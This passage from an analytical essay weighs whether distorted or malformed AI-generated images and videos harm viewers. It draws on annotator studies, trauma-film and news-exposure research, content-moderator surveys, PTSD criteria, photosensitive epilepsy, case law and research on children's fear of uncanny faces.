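They found categories using much the same method as Qu and colleagues, this time with 23 clusters and ten sample videos from each. They dropped the clusters that looked harmless and grouped the rest under five headings: "Distorted/Weird", "Terrifying", "Pornographic", "Violent/Bloody" and "Political".

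Next they recruited 600 people, of whom 197 failed an attention check. The remaining 403 each watched 30 videos and assigned any they thought unsafe to one of the five categories or to "other". The researchers combined these answers with their own assessments and classified 937 videos, or 44 percent of the total, as unsafe.

The category counts come to far more than that:

590 + 579 + 445 + 204 + 39 = 1,857

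This is because a video could belong to several categories, as Pang and colleagues note in the version they published at a security conference in February 2025. The average unsafe video was in about two. "Distorted/Weird" (590) and "Terrifying" (579) add up to 1,169, but there were only 937 unsafe videos, so the two categories must have shared at least 232. The 590 videos therefore include some with faults other than distortion, and some may have been considered unsafe mainly because of blood or monsters.

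The multiple labels are slightly puzzling because a video stayed in a category only if more than half of the people who called it unsafe had put it there. If each person could choose only one category, no video could have qualified for two. Either participants could choose several categories or the researchers' own assessments added some of the labels. In the second case, the counts would reflect public opinion less than they appear to.

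Another difficulty is that the "Distorted/Weird" category seems to include a good deal of general unpleasantness. The published codebook lists 41 sample videos in this category. Six came from a cluster of people with distorted facial features, and eight from a cluster of people with "broken and strange" faces and blood on them, which also appears under "Terrifying" and "Violent/Bloody". Thirteen came from clusters that the researchers described only as men looking pained or frustrated and a disheartened woman, though a sad woman is neither distorted nor weird.

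The researchers themselves labelled the videos from the study's two other generators after reviewing the participants' answers for MagicTime, so the counts of 571 and 586 distorted videos don't independently confirm the MagicTime result.

People are also more likely to use a category when it is offered to them. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser gave a well-known example in their 1981 book *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys*. When they asked Americans what was most important for children to learn to prepare for life, about 62 percent chose "to think for themselves" from a list. Only about 5 percent gave a similar answer when there was no list. Something similar could have happened here. A participant might have had no opinion about whether a twisted face is unsafe, but after a video or two they would have learned from the form that researchers consider distortion a kind of unsafe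 content.

The 590 figure is still some evidence of concern, since participants could always have called a distorted video safe. An open question has the opposite bias, because people leave out things they would readily agree with if asked. The true level of concern about distortion is probably between what the two studies suggest.

### Does disgust make people judge things more harshly?

One objection to these ratings is that distorted bodies disgust people, and disgusted people judge everything more severely. Psychologists have tested a version of this claim many times. In *Disgust as Embodied Moral Judgment* (2008), Simone Schnall and colleagues had people judge moral stories while smelling something foul or sitting at a filthy desk, or after recalling a disgusting experience or watching a revolting film clip. The disgusted participants tended to judge more harshly, but mainly if they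 usually paid close attention to their own bodily sensations.

Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined 50 such experiments in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (2015) and found an average effect of 0.11 standard deviations. If harm ratings on a five-point scale had a standard deviation of 1.2, an effect of that size would raise them by about 0.13 points. The effect disappeared when Landy and Goodwin adjusted for the tendency of journals to publish positive results. Schnall and colleagues replied that there is a real effect in people who are attentive to their bodies, which is hidden when results are averaged.

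Later replications have mostly supported the sceptics. In 2016, David Johnson and colleagues repeated the recall experiment with large samples and found neither the general effect nor a stronger one in people attentive to their bodies. In 2020, Eric Ghelfi and colleagues reported on 11 attempts to repeat an experiment with a bitter drink, using 1,137 people instead of the original 57. The effect was much smaller than in the first study, although disgusting tastes had looked more promising in the meta-analysis.

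All of these experiments tested incidental disgust, which comes from something unrelated to what the person is judging. They provide some evidence that a melting face won't lead an annotator to condemn the next, harmless picture, but they don't settle whether disgust makes the annotator rate the face itself more harshly.

An older study comes closer to that question. In *Affect, Culture, and Morality* (1993), Jonathan Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias asked 360 people in Brazil and the United States about acts that were offensive but hurt nobody, such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag. Students at elite universities mostly saw these as matters of convention or taste. Most other participants considered them morally wrong, and their judgments depended more on how much the act would bother them than on whether they thought it was harmful. People may therefore condemn something revolting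 without believing it does harm. The comparison with AI images is limited, though, because every story had someone to blame, unlike a picture that a program has drawn badly.

Wang and colleagues found such a link in their own data. They used GPT-4o to detect moral language in the comments, including language about "purity". Some psychologists define purity as a concern with avoiding physical or spiritual contamination, and connect it with disgust. Harm ratings were higher when comments used language about purity (a regression coefficient of 0.85), care (0.79) or equality (0.76).

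This is weak evidence about malformed outputs. In a test on 5,000 Reddit posts and comments that people had labelled, the model found only 20 percent of those that expressed purity concerns, and 69 percent of its purity labels were wrong. The words in the prompts that best predicted a purity comment were "nudity", "naked", "revealing" and the like, so the result probably reflects concern about sexual content rather than twisted faces. The paper also reports that annotators agreed less where purity language appeared, but its coefficient for agreement is positive, which would normally mean they agreed more.

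### A missed harm or a feeling with nowhere else to go

Wang and colleagues lean towards the view that annotators are detecting something safety teams have missed. They describe visual artifacts as an additional source of harm that standard tasks don't capture. They argue, reasonably, that viewers don't assess a picture's quality and content separately, so if a glitch makes a face look as if it's in pain, the viewer sees a person in pain.

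The argument works well for glitches that change what a picture seems to show. The boy on the wrong side of the railings looks as though he might fall, which could upset a parent for the same reason a flawless picture of the scene could. An annotator who marks a picture as violent because a badly drawn arm looks severed is applying the existing category correctly. A safety team should count such pictures, but it doesn't need a new category for distortion.

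Merely creepy faces are different because they show no apparent injury or danger. Annotators seem more likely to have been expressing a feeling through the only rating available. The form asked how "harmful or offensive" a picture was, so someone who found it unpleasant but harmless in Feinberg's sense could truthfully give it a high score. If a team later treated that score as a measure of harm, it would be counting offence as harm without anyone having decided to.

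Some annotators wrote that a picture was frightening but still marked it as not harmful, so people don't automatically rate an image as harmful because it makes them feel bad. An annotator who does call a distorted face harmful may therefore be doing more than reacting to that feeling. Some comments mention anxiety, trauma or mental health, which are claims about lasting effects. But these were mostly guesses about other people, and the paper's examples tend to concern subjects such as sexual harassment and the September 11 attacks, not badly drawn faces.

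Wang and colleagues' practical advice is better than their evidence that a harm is being missed. They suggest asking annotators separately how distorted a picture is and how much the distortion adds to its harmfulness. They would also let annotators give a main and a secondary reason for a rating, leave room for free comments, and distinguish harm to oneself from harm to others. They present these changes as a supplement to policy-based safety tests and don't propose counting distorted pictures toward a violation rate.

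They doubt that annotators can reliably keep safety and quality apart, and suggest that researchers may have to separate the two when they analyze the answers. Even so, a separate question about distortion would give people somewhere else to register a complaint. Those who regard artifacts as quality defects could also track the distortion score separately from the safety score.

Wang and colleagues expect most quality problems to fade as generators improve, but warn that some may persist for groups and settings that are scarce in the training data. That is a reason to watch artifacts closely, whatever people call them. If a generator still drew Nigerian weddings with mangled guests long after it had learned to draw American weddings properly, the pattern would be unfair even if no single picture harmed anyone.

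A fairly cheap experiment could help decide between the two readings. Researchers would generate malformed clips from innocent prompts, such as the chicken dance, and randomly assign viewers to one of three forms. One would list "Distorted/Weird" among the unsafe categories, another would leave it out, and the third would leave it out but ask about picture quality first. If far fewer people called the clips unsafe when they could first criticize the picture quality, then the original raters were mostly expressing distaste. If about as many did so on all three forms, that would be good reason to believe that people really regard these clips as unsafe.

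## Clinical studies and legal tests of when distress becomes injury

Some annotators who rated AI-generated pictures predicted that other people would suffer anxiety or trauma. Checking such a prediction takes days or months, far longer than the few seconds it takes to rate a picture. The longer studies come from other fields, where psychologists have followed adults who watched violent films, saw terrorist attacks on the news or moderated social media for a living.

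Such a study needs a way to tell injury from ordinary distress. Osman (2025), in *Laws are introduced globally to reduce psychological harm online*, recommends a definition that the psychologist Amanda Heath proposed the same year: "a sustained drop in stable functioning, negatively impacting wellbeing". Osman would judge severity by recovery time, as with a physical injury. By this definition, a month of lost sleep is probably harm, while a shudder that passes in a minute isn't. This is a much higher bar than in the York group's *Risk of What?*, which counts temporary frustration as harm.

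### Trauma films

Psychologists study the after-effects of disturbing footage with a method called the trauma film paradigm. Healthy volunteers watch something distressing, such as the aftermath of real car crashes, then keep a diary of intrusive memories for about a week (Clark and Mackay, 2015, *Mental Imagery and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder*). These are images or sounds from the film that come to mind uninvited. Intrusive memories are also a main symptom of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Most volunteers have at least one intrusive memory of the film, and the average across 16 studies with 458 people was five or six.

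The number of intrusive memories varies with the film and the method. Clark, Holmes and colleagues (2016), in *Intrusive memories to traumatic footage*, showed scenes of death and serious injury to 35 people in a brain scanner, who then reported an average of 8.7 intrusive memories. Almost half came during a six-minute scan soon after the film, while participants lay still and pressed a button whenever a memory appeared. Meister, Rosi-Andersen and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of doxycycline on intrusive experimental trauma memory*, showed healthy women a 13-minute scene from the feature film *Irréversible* that depicts violence against a woman. About 92 percent of the participants had intrusive memories, with an average of 3.5 over eight days.

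The memories fade quickly. Meister and colleagues found that the memories became 29 percent less frequent with each unit of time. If the unit was a day, as seems likely, the frequency halved in about two days and fell to 9 percent of its starting level after a week (0.71^7 ≈ 0.09). *Experimental trauma rapidly modifies functional connectivity* similarly describes symptoms after a trauma film as lasting hours or days and declining within a week. *The Prospective Influence of Trait Alexithymia on Intrusive Memories*, a small experiment with 26 people, also found a clear drop by the third day after the film.

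Participants in trauma-film studies don't usually regard the experience as damaging. *No more than discomfort* (2023) compared reactions to a trauma film with reactions to a pleasant film or mental tasks. People who saw the trauma film generally reported low to moderate negative emotions and considered taking part no worse than everyday stress. By Heath's definition, most of them suffered no harm. But researchers screen out the people most likely to react badly. Meister and colleagues, for example, had physicians check every volunteer's physical and mental health and excluded anyone with a history of interpersonal violence.

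A backwards head that appears briefly, with nobody hurt, is a much weaker stimulus than any of these films. Meister and colleagues had volunteers sit in a dark room, chins on a rest, and watch an assault as if they were witnesses. If that leaves healthy adults with a few memories that mostly fade within a week, a fused hand should leave them with very little. This inference could fail if distorted bodies disturb people in a way that violence doesn't, but there is no evidence of that in these studies.

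Two of the experiments show that intrusive memories depend on what the footage depicts. Clark and colleagues included 16 control scenes that had never caused an intrusive memory in about 200 earlier viewers. One showed emergency workers at an accident with no visible death or injury, whereas a scene with an injured victim did cause such memories. *Lights … action* (Arnaudova and Hagenaars, 2017) compared unpleasant films on four themes (physical, sexual, traffic and food) with neutral and pleasant films on the same themes. The unpleasant films caused more intrusive memories. They also differed in how many they caused and how much disgust they evoked, though viewers rated them equally unpleasant overall.

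Neither experiment separates the effect of artifacts from that of depicted violence, because neither included a distorted body that was otherwise harmless. Researchers could fill this gap fairly cheaply by adding clips of such bodies to the same diary procedure.

### Real atrocities on the news

People can watch coverage of an attack for days, far longer than a trauma film lasts. Holman, Garfin and Silver surveyed 4,675 American adults two to four weeks after the Boston Marathon bombings of April 2013 (*Media's role in broadcasting acute stress following the Boston Marathon bombings*, 2014). The respondents' average score on a scale of acute stress was 43. People who had followed the coverage for six or more hours a day during the first week scored about 16 points higher than those who had followed it for less than an hour and a half a day. Direct exposure to the bombings added only about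 6 points.

The survey doesn't really show that watching the bombings was worse than being there, though *It matters what you see* (Holman, Garfin and Silver, 2024), the team's later review, comes close to saying so. "Direct exposure" mostly meant having someone close at the site, and only about 53 respondents had been at or near it themselves. Most people also coped well; only 4.5 percent of the whole sample had high acute stress.

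Holman and colleagues also report in their review that people who more often saw bloody images of the bombings had more post-traumatic symptoms and poorer functioning six months later, even after the researchers adjusted for hours of viewing. This result is much closer to Heath's sustained drop in functioning than anything in the trauma-film studies. But they acknowledge that the evidence is correlational. Distressed people may look for more coverage, and the team found signs of a cycle in which distress after one attack predicted more viewing after the next. The team adjusted for people's earlier mental health, which helps with this problem but can't remove it.

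Rates were much higher in Israel after the Hamas attacks of October 7, 2023, in which the attackers filmed the violence and distributed the footage themselves. For *Social media impact and smartwatch monitoring* (2025), Yamin, Lev-Ari and colleagues surveyed 2,341 Jewish Israeli adults who had not been evacuated and whose immediate family members had not been killed, injured or abducted. After seven to eight weeks, 22.9 percent had probable PTSD. The rate was 7.7 percent among people who had watched no news or gory videos in the first week, and 31.7 percent among those who had watched at least five gory videos and more than eight hours of news a day.

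After seven months, 16 percent of those who answered a second survey still had probable PTSD, though about 30 percent of the original panel had dropped out. These results come from a questionnaire, and a diagnosis requires a clinical interview. The country was also at war throughout, so the videos can't account for all the symptoms.

Two 2026 studies link gun violence in the United States, or news coverage of it, to poorer mental health, but they add little about images. In *Silent echoes*, Mishra and Coleman (2026) used survey data from about 1.09 million adults and found more anxiety and depression after mass shootings. They compared periods, so their results don't distinguish people who saw footage from people who only heard the news. HealthDay's *How gun violence news coverage is harming America's mental health* (2026) reports on a study that linked heavier exposure to such coverage with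 symptoms of depression.

All of this coverage was about real people who had died or were in danger, so it is poor evidence about a dancer who doesn't exist. It also can't separate the effect of seeing a damaged body from the effect of knowing that someone was hurt.

### Moderators, labellers and testers

Content moderators repeatedly see disturbing material because their job is to remove it. Until recently, much of the evidence about their health came from anonymous online surveys, in which traumatized moderators may have been more willing than others to take part. In one such survey, 34.6 percent of respondents had moderate to severe psychological distress.

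Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, tried to avoid this problem by surveying a single company with about 200 moderators. Of the 160 who replied, 24.4 percent had moderate to severe distress. This suggests that self-selection had inflated the earlier figure, but the company's moderators were also younger, more often male and mostly in Asia, and had spent less than half as long in the job.

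Even an 80 percent response rate leaves a lot of uncertainty. About 39 of the 160 were distressed. If none of the 40 people who didn't reply were distressed, the true rate would be 39 / 200 = 19.5 percent, and if all of them were, it would be 79 / 200 = 39.5 percent. Even these limits are impossible to calculate for an open online survey, because nobody knows how many people saw the invitation. Both kinds of survey can also miss moderators who have already quit because of the work.

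Moderators who saw distressing content every day scored about 4.5 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it less often. Those who saw it weekly or monthly scored almost the same as those who saw it more rarely, so the added distress seems to come with daily exposure. But half of the 89 moderators who had moved from customer support said the change had improved their wellbeing.

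*Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) describes a moderator with PTSD. This single case shows that moderators can become seriously ill, but not how often they do.

There is less evidence on people who label data for AI companies or test their models. Four Kenyan workers who had labelled violent and sexual text for OpenAI told *Time* magazine in 2023 that the work had left them mentally scarred, but four interviews can't show how common such harm is. *When Testing AI Tests Us* is about red-teamers, who deliberately provoke models into producing harmful output and then document it. It relies partly on a comparison with moderators, which is reasonable for a tester who spends the day generating realistic gore but much less persuasive for one who checks whether generated hands have the right number of fingers.

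The moderators at the company reported seeing hate speech, humiliation and child sexual abuse material, so their symptoms can't be used to predict the effects of repeatedly seeing images of melted faces.

### The media rule in the diagnosis of PTSD

Under DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, a diagnosis of PTSD requires exposure to actual or threatened death, serious injury or sexual violence. Repeated or extreme exposure to the details of such events can count, but exposure through electronic media, television, films or pictures counts only if it is part of someone's work. The symptoms must also last more than a month.

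A moderator who reviews murder videos can therefore qualify for a PTSD diagnosis, while someone who watches the same videos at home can't qualify through the viewing alone. As a result, many of the people with "probable PTSD" in the survey by Yamin and colleagues could not have received the diagnosis, however bad their symptoms were. Yamin and colleagues ask whether the rule should be wider, but they acknowledge the worry about concept creep and see a fundamental difference between suffering an atrocity and watching one online.

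A malformed picture fails an earlier part of the rule because it involves no actual or threatened death, injury or sexual violence. This is true even for a professional tester who looks at such pictures all day.

The rule has limited use outside psychiatry because it defines only one disorder. Someone could in principle develop a phobia or another anxiety disorder after seeing a picture without meeting the criteria for PTSD. The rule shows that clinicians don't regard ordinary viewing as trauma, but it doesn't rule out pictures making someone ill.

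### Flashing images

Flashing images are the clearest case of meaningless output that injures people. In December 1997, an episode of the cartoon *Pokémon* on Japanese television included a few seconds of red and blue light alternating 12 times a second. (*Red‐light flashing pens and seizures in children* gives the length as six seconds, and *Case of convulsive seizure developing during electroretinographic recordings* gives it as four.) The sequence caused seizures in 685 children, according to *Electroclinical characteristics of photosensitive epilepsy*. About three quarters of them had never had a seizure before.

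About one person in 4,000 has photosensitive epilepsy, according to a figure that *International Guidelines for Photosensitive Epilepsy* describes as often cited. A seizure starts when flashing light or a strong pattern stimulates enough neurons in the visual part of the brain, so the size of the flashing area matters as well as how fast it flashes. Some susceptible people don't know they are, because they have never encountered a stimulus strong enough to cause a seizure.

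Guidelines on flashing images began in the United Kingdom and Japan and later spread internationally. They restrict flashing that is faster than three times a second and covers more than a quarter of the screen, as well as certain colour changes and moving patterns. Seizures linked to television became less common in Japan after the rules came in.

A video generator could break these limits by accident. At 24 frames a second, a clip alternating between bright and dark frames would flash 12 times a second, the same rate as the *Pokémon* sequence and four times the limit. Flicker is a familiar artifact in generated video, although most of it is probably too faint or too small to be dangerous. A clip could pass tests of anatomy such as *HumanScore* and still flash dangerously. Broadcasters already use software to check programmes for flashing, and developers could check generated clips the same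 way before anyone sees them.

Dangerous flashing belongs in a harm taxonomy whether or not images of backwards heads do. It causes a physical injury, a seizure, by a known mechanism, and testers can measure the flashing without asking anyone how they feel. It is also a counterexample to the argument that an artifact can't be a safety matter because it has no meaning. But it lends little support to a category for creepy pictures, because the seizure doesn't depend on whether the viewer finds the picture disturbing.

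### Where the law draws the line

The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act, which regulates social media, search engines and some other online services, has the broadest legal definition of harm discussed here. Under *Online Safety Act 2023, Section 234* (2023), harm means "physical or psychological harm", with no minimum severity. It includes cumulative harm from repeatedly encountering the same kind of content, for example because an algorithm keeps recommending it. Osman complains that laws of this kind neither define psychological harm nor explain how to prove that a particular piece of content caused it.

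Section 234 doesn't ban anything by itself, and other parts of the Act add conditions. Legal content that the Act doesn't name counts as harmful to children only if it presents a material risk of "significant harm" to an appreciable number of them. Before the Act passed, the government dropped its plan for similar duties to protect adults from legal but harmful content. A creepy picture might therefore count as psychologically harmful to an adult under section 234 without the platform having to do anything about it.

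The definition also doesn't apply to the Act's communications offences. One of these covers sending a message that the sender knows to be false, intending to cause "non-trivial" psychological or physical harm, without a reasonable excuse. The Act doesn't explain what makes harm trivial. Another covers sending flashing images to hurt people with epilepsy, where harm includes alarm and distress as well as seizures. Both offences came into force on 31 January 2024, according to the Public Defender Service's *The Online Safety Act 2023*. Both require intent, so a generator's accidental flicker or fused hand would not be enough for either.

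Negligence law is more relevant to artifacts because it deals with carelessness. English courts generally award compensation for purely mental suffering only if the claimant has a recognised psychiatric illness. Fright, grief and disgust are not enough. Courts have also been sceptical of claims based on events seen on a screen. In *Alcock v Chief Constable of South Yorkshire Police* (1991), the House of Lords rejected claims by relatives who had watched the Hillsborough stadium disaster live on television. The judges reasoned that watching the broadcast, which didn't show recognisable individuals suffering, was not equivalent to being there.

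The Canadian case *Mustapha v Culligan* (2008) closely resembles the problem of artifacts. A man saw a dead fly in an unopened bottle of drinking water and developed major depression, a phobia and anxiety. The Supreme Court accepted that he had a real injury and that the company had been careless. He still lost, because the company could not reasonably have foreseen that a person of ordinary fortitude would become ill from seeing the fly. The court distinguished psychological injury, which must be "serious and prolonged", from ordinary upsets. It also left open the possibility of a different result when a company knows that a customer is unusually sensitive.

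A malformed picture is much like the fly, an unwanted and disgusting flaw in something the customer asked for. By the same reasoning, a developer would rarely be liable to an ordinary adult, even one who became ill. The developer's position would be weaker if it had been warned that a user was vulnerable and kept showing them the pictures.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 mentions psychological harm among the harms AI may cause but doesn't define it, and its operative rules set higher thresholds. For example, the ban on manipulative AI applies only when the AI causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to, and harm to a person's health counts as a "serious incident" only if it is serious or fatal. A briefly unpleasant picture would not meet either threshold.

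### Factors that make injury more likely

Six factors recur in the studies and the legal tests: severity, duration, repetition, realism, choice and prior vulnerability. The evidence for them is uneven.

Repeated exposure correlates fairly consistently with more symptoms. Heavy news viewers and moderators with daily exposure had the most symptoms. The US science funding agency NSF, which reported on the Boston research, cautioned that a single article or programme would not necessarily raise anyone's stress.

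There is also good evidence that prior vulnerability is a risk factor. In the Boston survey, people with earlier mental health problems had more acute stress. Yamin and colleagues studied a second group, who wore smartwatches and gave daily reports. Those who later had probable PTSD were already more stressed in the week before the attacks.

The effect of realism is harder to assess. In one experiment described in Holman and colleagues' 2024 review, researchers showed people gory photographs and said they were either real or from Hollywood films. Men rated the pictures less negatively when they believed they were fake, but women rated both equally. *Irréversible* is also fiction, yet it caused intrusive memories in nearly everyone. An obvious artifact might reassure viewers by showing that a picture is AI-generated, but the review lists reactions to such images as an open question.

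There is less evidence on whether choosing to watch makes a difference. Holman and colleagues worry about news screens in airports and petrol stations, partly because surprise may add to the distress. Trauma-film volunteers have agreed to take part, and in the 2026 protocol *Mechanisms through which sleep influences intrusive memories* they learn what the unpleasant scenes contain before they watch. That could soften their reactions. But the heaviest news viewers had the most symptoms, even though many of them presumably chose to keep watching.

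Applied to adults who see malformed output, the factors look like this:

| Factor | Typical case | More worrying case |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Odd anatomy, with nobody apparently hurt | A limb that looks freshly severed |
| Duration | Unease for seconds or minutes | Poor sleep or anxiety for weeks |
| Repetition | An occasional bad clip | A feed or a job that supplies hundreds a day |
| Realism | A picture that is plainly generated | Footage that the viewer takes for a real injury |
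| Choice | A user who knows that generators make mistakes | A stranger who meets the clip on autoplay |
| Prior vulnerability | A healthy adult | Someone with PTSD or a severe anxiety disorder |

A tester who has only the picture can judge how severe and realistic it looks, but the other four factors depend on the viewer or on how the product delivers the picture.

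## Studies of fear and uncanniness in children

Most of the evidence so far comes from adults, but much of the worry about malformed output concerns young children. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that shows AI-generated video to young children and measures whether it frightens them. Of the closest recent studies, *Enjoyment of AI-generated stories blending art and science* (2025) examined how AI-generated stories affected preschoolers' attitudes to the environment, and *Children's susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence* (Langer, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether children could tell AI-generated pictures and texts from human-made ones. Predictions of how a three-year-old would react to a backwards head therefore have to rely on older research about robots, altered faces and frightening television.

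### When the uncanny response appears

*Infants prefer the faces of strangers or mothers to morphed faces* (Matsuda, Okamoto and colleagues, 2012) tested 51 babies aged about 7 to 13 months. Each baby sat on a parent's lap in front of a screen that showed two moving faces side by side for ten seconds, while an eye tracker recorded where the baby looked. The faces were the baby's mother, a stranger, and a half-and-half blend of the two. Babies looked at their mothers and at strangers for about the same time, and at the blends for less.

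The difference was significant in babies of nine months and older but not in the youngest group. Matsuda and colleagues conclude that the effect strengthens with age, but this goes a little beyond their data, because a direct test for a change with age found nothing significant. In a control, babies looked equally at a stranger's face and a blend of two strangers' faces, so any artifacts of the blending didn't put them off. The study's finding is therefore about faces that are almost familiar.

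A baby might also look away from a face out of boredom. Matsuda and colleagues think unease is more likely, partly because adults found the blends uncanny, but admit they can't tell which it was. Jarrett (2012), in *At what age do babies enter the uncanny valley?*, raised the same problem with earlier infant research, noting that critics may think it a leap to infer an adult feeling from how long a baby looks. Strait and colleagues add that the infant studies used very few faces.

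Long looks are just as hard to interpret. In *A Non-Humanoid Robot in the "Uncanny Valley"* (Yamamoto, Tanaka and colleagues, 2009), 16 two- and three-year-olds met a small silicone robot. For half, the robot responded to what they did, and for the others it replayed the same movements regardless. During the first 100 seconds, children with the responsive robot tended to stay beside their mothers, although they watched it about as much as the other group watched theirs. With eight children in each group, this is only suggestive, but a toddler who stares at a strange clip could likewise be wary of it. A video service that treats watch time as a sign of enjoyment would miss that wariness.

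Researchers can ask older children how they feel. For *Creepiness Creeps In*, Brink, Gray and Wellman (2019) questioned 240 children and teenagers aged 3 to 18, most of them visitors to a natural history museum. Each watched a 16-second video of a robot called Kaspar moving its head. Half saw its humanlike face, and half saw it from behind, with only the wiring visible. They then said whether the robot was nice or creepy and whether it made them feel weird or happy. Anyone who chose "creepy" or "weird" also said how much. To allow for differences in how children used the scale, the researchers subtracted each child's score for a friendlier robot, Nao, from their score for Kaspar.

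Younger children found the two views about equally creepy, and neither very creepy. From about age nine, children found the humanlike face creepier than the wiring, and the gap widened through the teens. Nine isn't a sharp boundary, because the analysis assumed a steady trend with age. The standardized effect of seeing the face was 0.13 at age eight and 0.18 at age nine, and only the second was statistically significant. With a larger sample, the boundary might have been earlier.

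Brink and colleagues also asked children whether the robot could think, choose, feel pain and so on. Young children who thought it had more of a mind found it less creepy, and this link faded with age. The researchers suggest that older children have learned not to expect minds in machines, so a machine that seems to have one disturbs them. A melting face in a cartoon doesn't violate that expectation, so the absence of the effect in four-year-olds is weak evidence that such artifacts don't disturb them.

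A side test in the same study is more relevant to artifacts. To check that the youngest children understood the questions, the researchers showed 20 three-year-olds pairs of toys, one ordinary and one modelled on the strange toys in the film *Toy Story*. When asked which toy was creepy, 95 percent chose the strange one. When asked which toy in another pair made them feel weird, 85 percent chose the strange one. Three-year-olds evidently notice when a toy looks wrong. But they had to pick one toy from each pair, so their answers don't show that either toy upset them.

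*The uncanny valley effect in typically developing children* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2018) found an uncanny valley well before age nine. The study tested 26 typically developing and 26 autistic children aged about five to seven, with only one girl in each group. Six of the ten pictures showed a cartoon woman and a real one, each with eyes at normal size, 25 percent larger and 50 percent larger. The other four were blends of the cartoon and real faces with the largest eyes. Children saw 90 pairs of pictures and pressed a button for the face they liked more.

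Typically developing children liked the faces less as the eyes grew. Among the faces with the largest eyes, their liking also fell as the faces became more realistic, up to 80 percent real, and then recovered. Autistic children had no clear preferences, even though they spent a similar share of the time looking at the eyes. They may not have noticed the changes or may not have minded them.

To analyze the choices, the researchers adapted the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each picture a preference value a and assumes that

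probability of choosing A over B = a(A) / (a(A) + a(B)).

If face A has a value of 2 and face B a value of 1, a child picks A two thirds of the time. Doubling both values doesn't change that proportion, so the model can rank the faces but can't show whether a child disliked any of them.

Feng and colleagues suggest that their result differs from that of Brink and colleagues because young children find it easier to pick a favourite than to use a rating scale, and because the two studies used different pictures. The second reason seems especially important for artifacts, since oversized eyes are a flaw in a familiar kind of face, whereas Kaspar was an intact robot. Children of five or six probably prefer normal faces to distorted ones, but none of these experiments measured whether distorted faces frighten them.

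### What frightens children on screen

Research on television measures fear more directly. The communication researcher Joanne Cantor and her colleagues asked parents which programmes had frightened their children. About 40 percent of parents of preschoolers named *The Incredible Hulk*, in which a mild-mannered man turns into a huge green monster and rescues people. The team then showed clips to children aged 3 to 5 and 9 to 11, according to Education Week (1996). The danger before the Hulk arrived frightened the older children, and they were relieved when he appeared. The younger children became more afraid when they saw him, apparently because they didn't understand that the monster was still the same gentle man.

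In another experiment, described in Cantor's *Fear and the Media*, children watched one of four versions of a story in which a woman looked either grandmotherly or grotesque and acted either kindly or cruelly. Preschoolers relied more on her looks than older children did when judging how nice she was and predicting what she would do next. Children aged 6 to 10 gave more weight to her behaviour.

Cantor found that preschoolers are generally more easily frightened by things that look scary but are harmless than by things that look attractive but are dangerous. As children grow up, plausible threats frighten them more and fantastic ones less. They also begin to fear abstract dangers. *The Day After*, an American television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, disturbed older children more than younger ones. During the Gulf War, young children feared the exploding missiles they saw on the news,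 while teenagers worried that the conflict would spread.

A malformed character can look scary while being harmless, so preschoolers may be the viewers most likely to be frightened by one. Visual transformations are a particular problem. Glenn Sparks, another media researcher, told Purdue News (*Big-screen fear coming too soon for kids*, 2003) that young children have difficulty understanding them and that those under six rely on physical appearance to guide their reactions. AI-generated video often includes unplanned transformations, like the liquefying limbs in The Markup's dance clips.

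The comparison has limits, because *The Incredible Hulk* made the Hulk look menacing on purpose, whereas a sixth finger in an AI image is an accident. A cheerful cartoon dog with an extra leg might amuse a child. The research on uncanniness also suggests that almost human figures bother young children less than adults. A reasonable guess is that a face that melts or turns monstrous could terrify a three-year-old, while many of the subtler faults that unsettle adults would go unnoticed.

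### How long the fear lasts

Most adults can remember a film or programme that frightened them as children. A University of Michigan survey (*Long-term fright reactions extend beyond scary movies, TV shows*, 2016) asked about frights whose emotional effect outlasted the scene. Of nearly 220 participants, 165 remembered one from before age 13. This was reported as 93 percent, which implies that only about 178 people answered the question. Blood, injections and injuries were the most common cause, and monsters such as zombies and aliens were another leading cause. According to Medical Xpress (2016), 39 percent said the effects lasted for years and disrupted normal behaviour such as sleeping and eating.

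Cantor describes a similar survey that she and Kristen Harrison published in 1999. A third of the students who remembered a fright said its effects had lasted more than a year. Over a quarter said they still felt the effects, an average of six years after seeing the programme or film. Typical effects included refusing to swim after *Jaws* and feeling anxious in the shower after *Psycho*.

These surveys show that lasting fear is a common experience, but not that any particular programme is likely to cause it. Suppose a child watches 1,000 programmes and films before turning 13, and each has an independent 0.27 percent chance of leaving a lasting fright. The probability of at least one is

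1 − (1 − 0.0027)^1,000 ≈ 0.93,

which matches the Michigan figure even though only about one programme in 370 does this. People also misremember how long a childhood fear lasted, and may blame a film for a fear that they already had.

Pearce and Field (2016), in *The impact of "scary" TV and film on children's internalizing emotions*, combined studies of how such material affects fear, anxiety, sadness and sleep. The average correlation was r = 0.18, so exposure to scary material accounts for roughly 3 percent of the variation between children in these outcomes. If half the children in a sample had watched something scary, this would correspond to a gap of about 0.37 standard deviations between them and the other half. The effect was larger in children under ten, and it didn't depend significantly on whether the material was violent or whether it was fact or fiction.

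A small average effect could arise if every child became slightly more anxious, or if one child in ten became much more anxious and the others didn't change. Pearce and Field contrast their average with the dramatic effects that studies found in individual children. In a university press release, *Scary TV's impact on kids is overstated, say psychologists* (Hakner, 2015), Field says most children aren't affected much and suggests that anxious or introverted children may be less resilient. The average from experiments is also probably too low for the most frightening material, because researchers can't ethically terrify children. Cantor's team, for example, used short, relatively mild clips.

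Surveys of everyday viewing avoid that problem but can't establish causes. Cantor cites a 1998 survey of 2,000 schoolchildren in Ohio in which those who watched more television had more symptoms of anxiety, depression and post-traumatic stress. Anxious children might watch more television to distract themselves, or lonely children might both watch more and worry more. By contrast, *Children's Direct Fright and Worry Reactions to Violence* found that light viewers were more frightened than heavy viewers of specific threats, such as murder and house fires. Heavy viewers may get used to such threats, or children who scare easily may avoid television.

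### Three possible injuries

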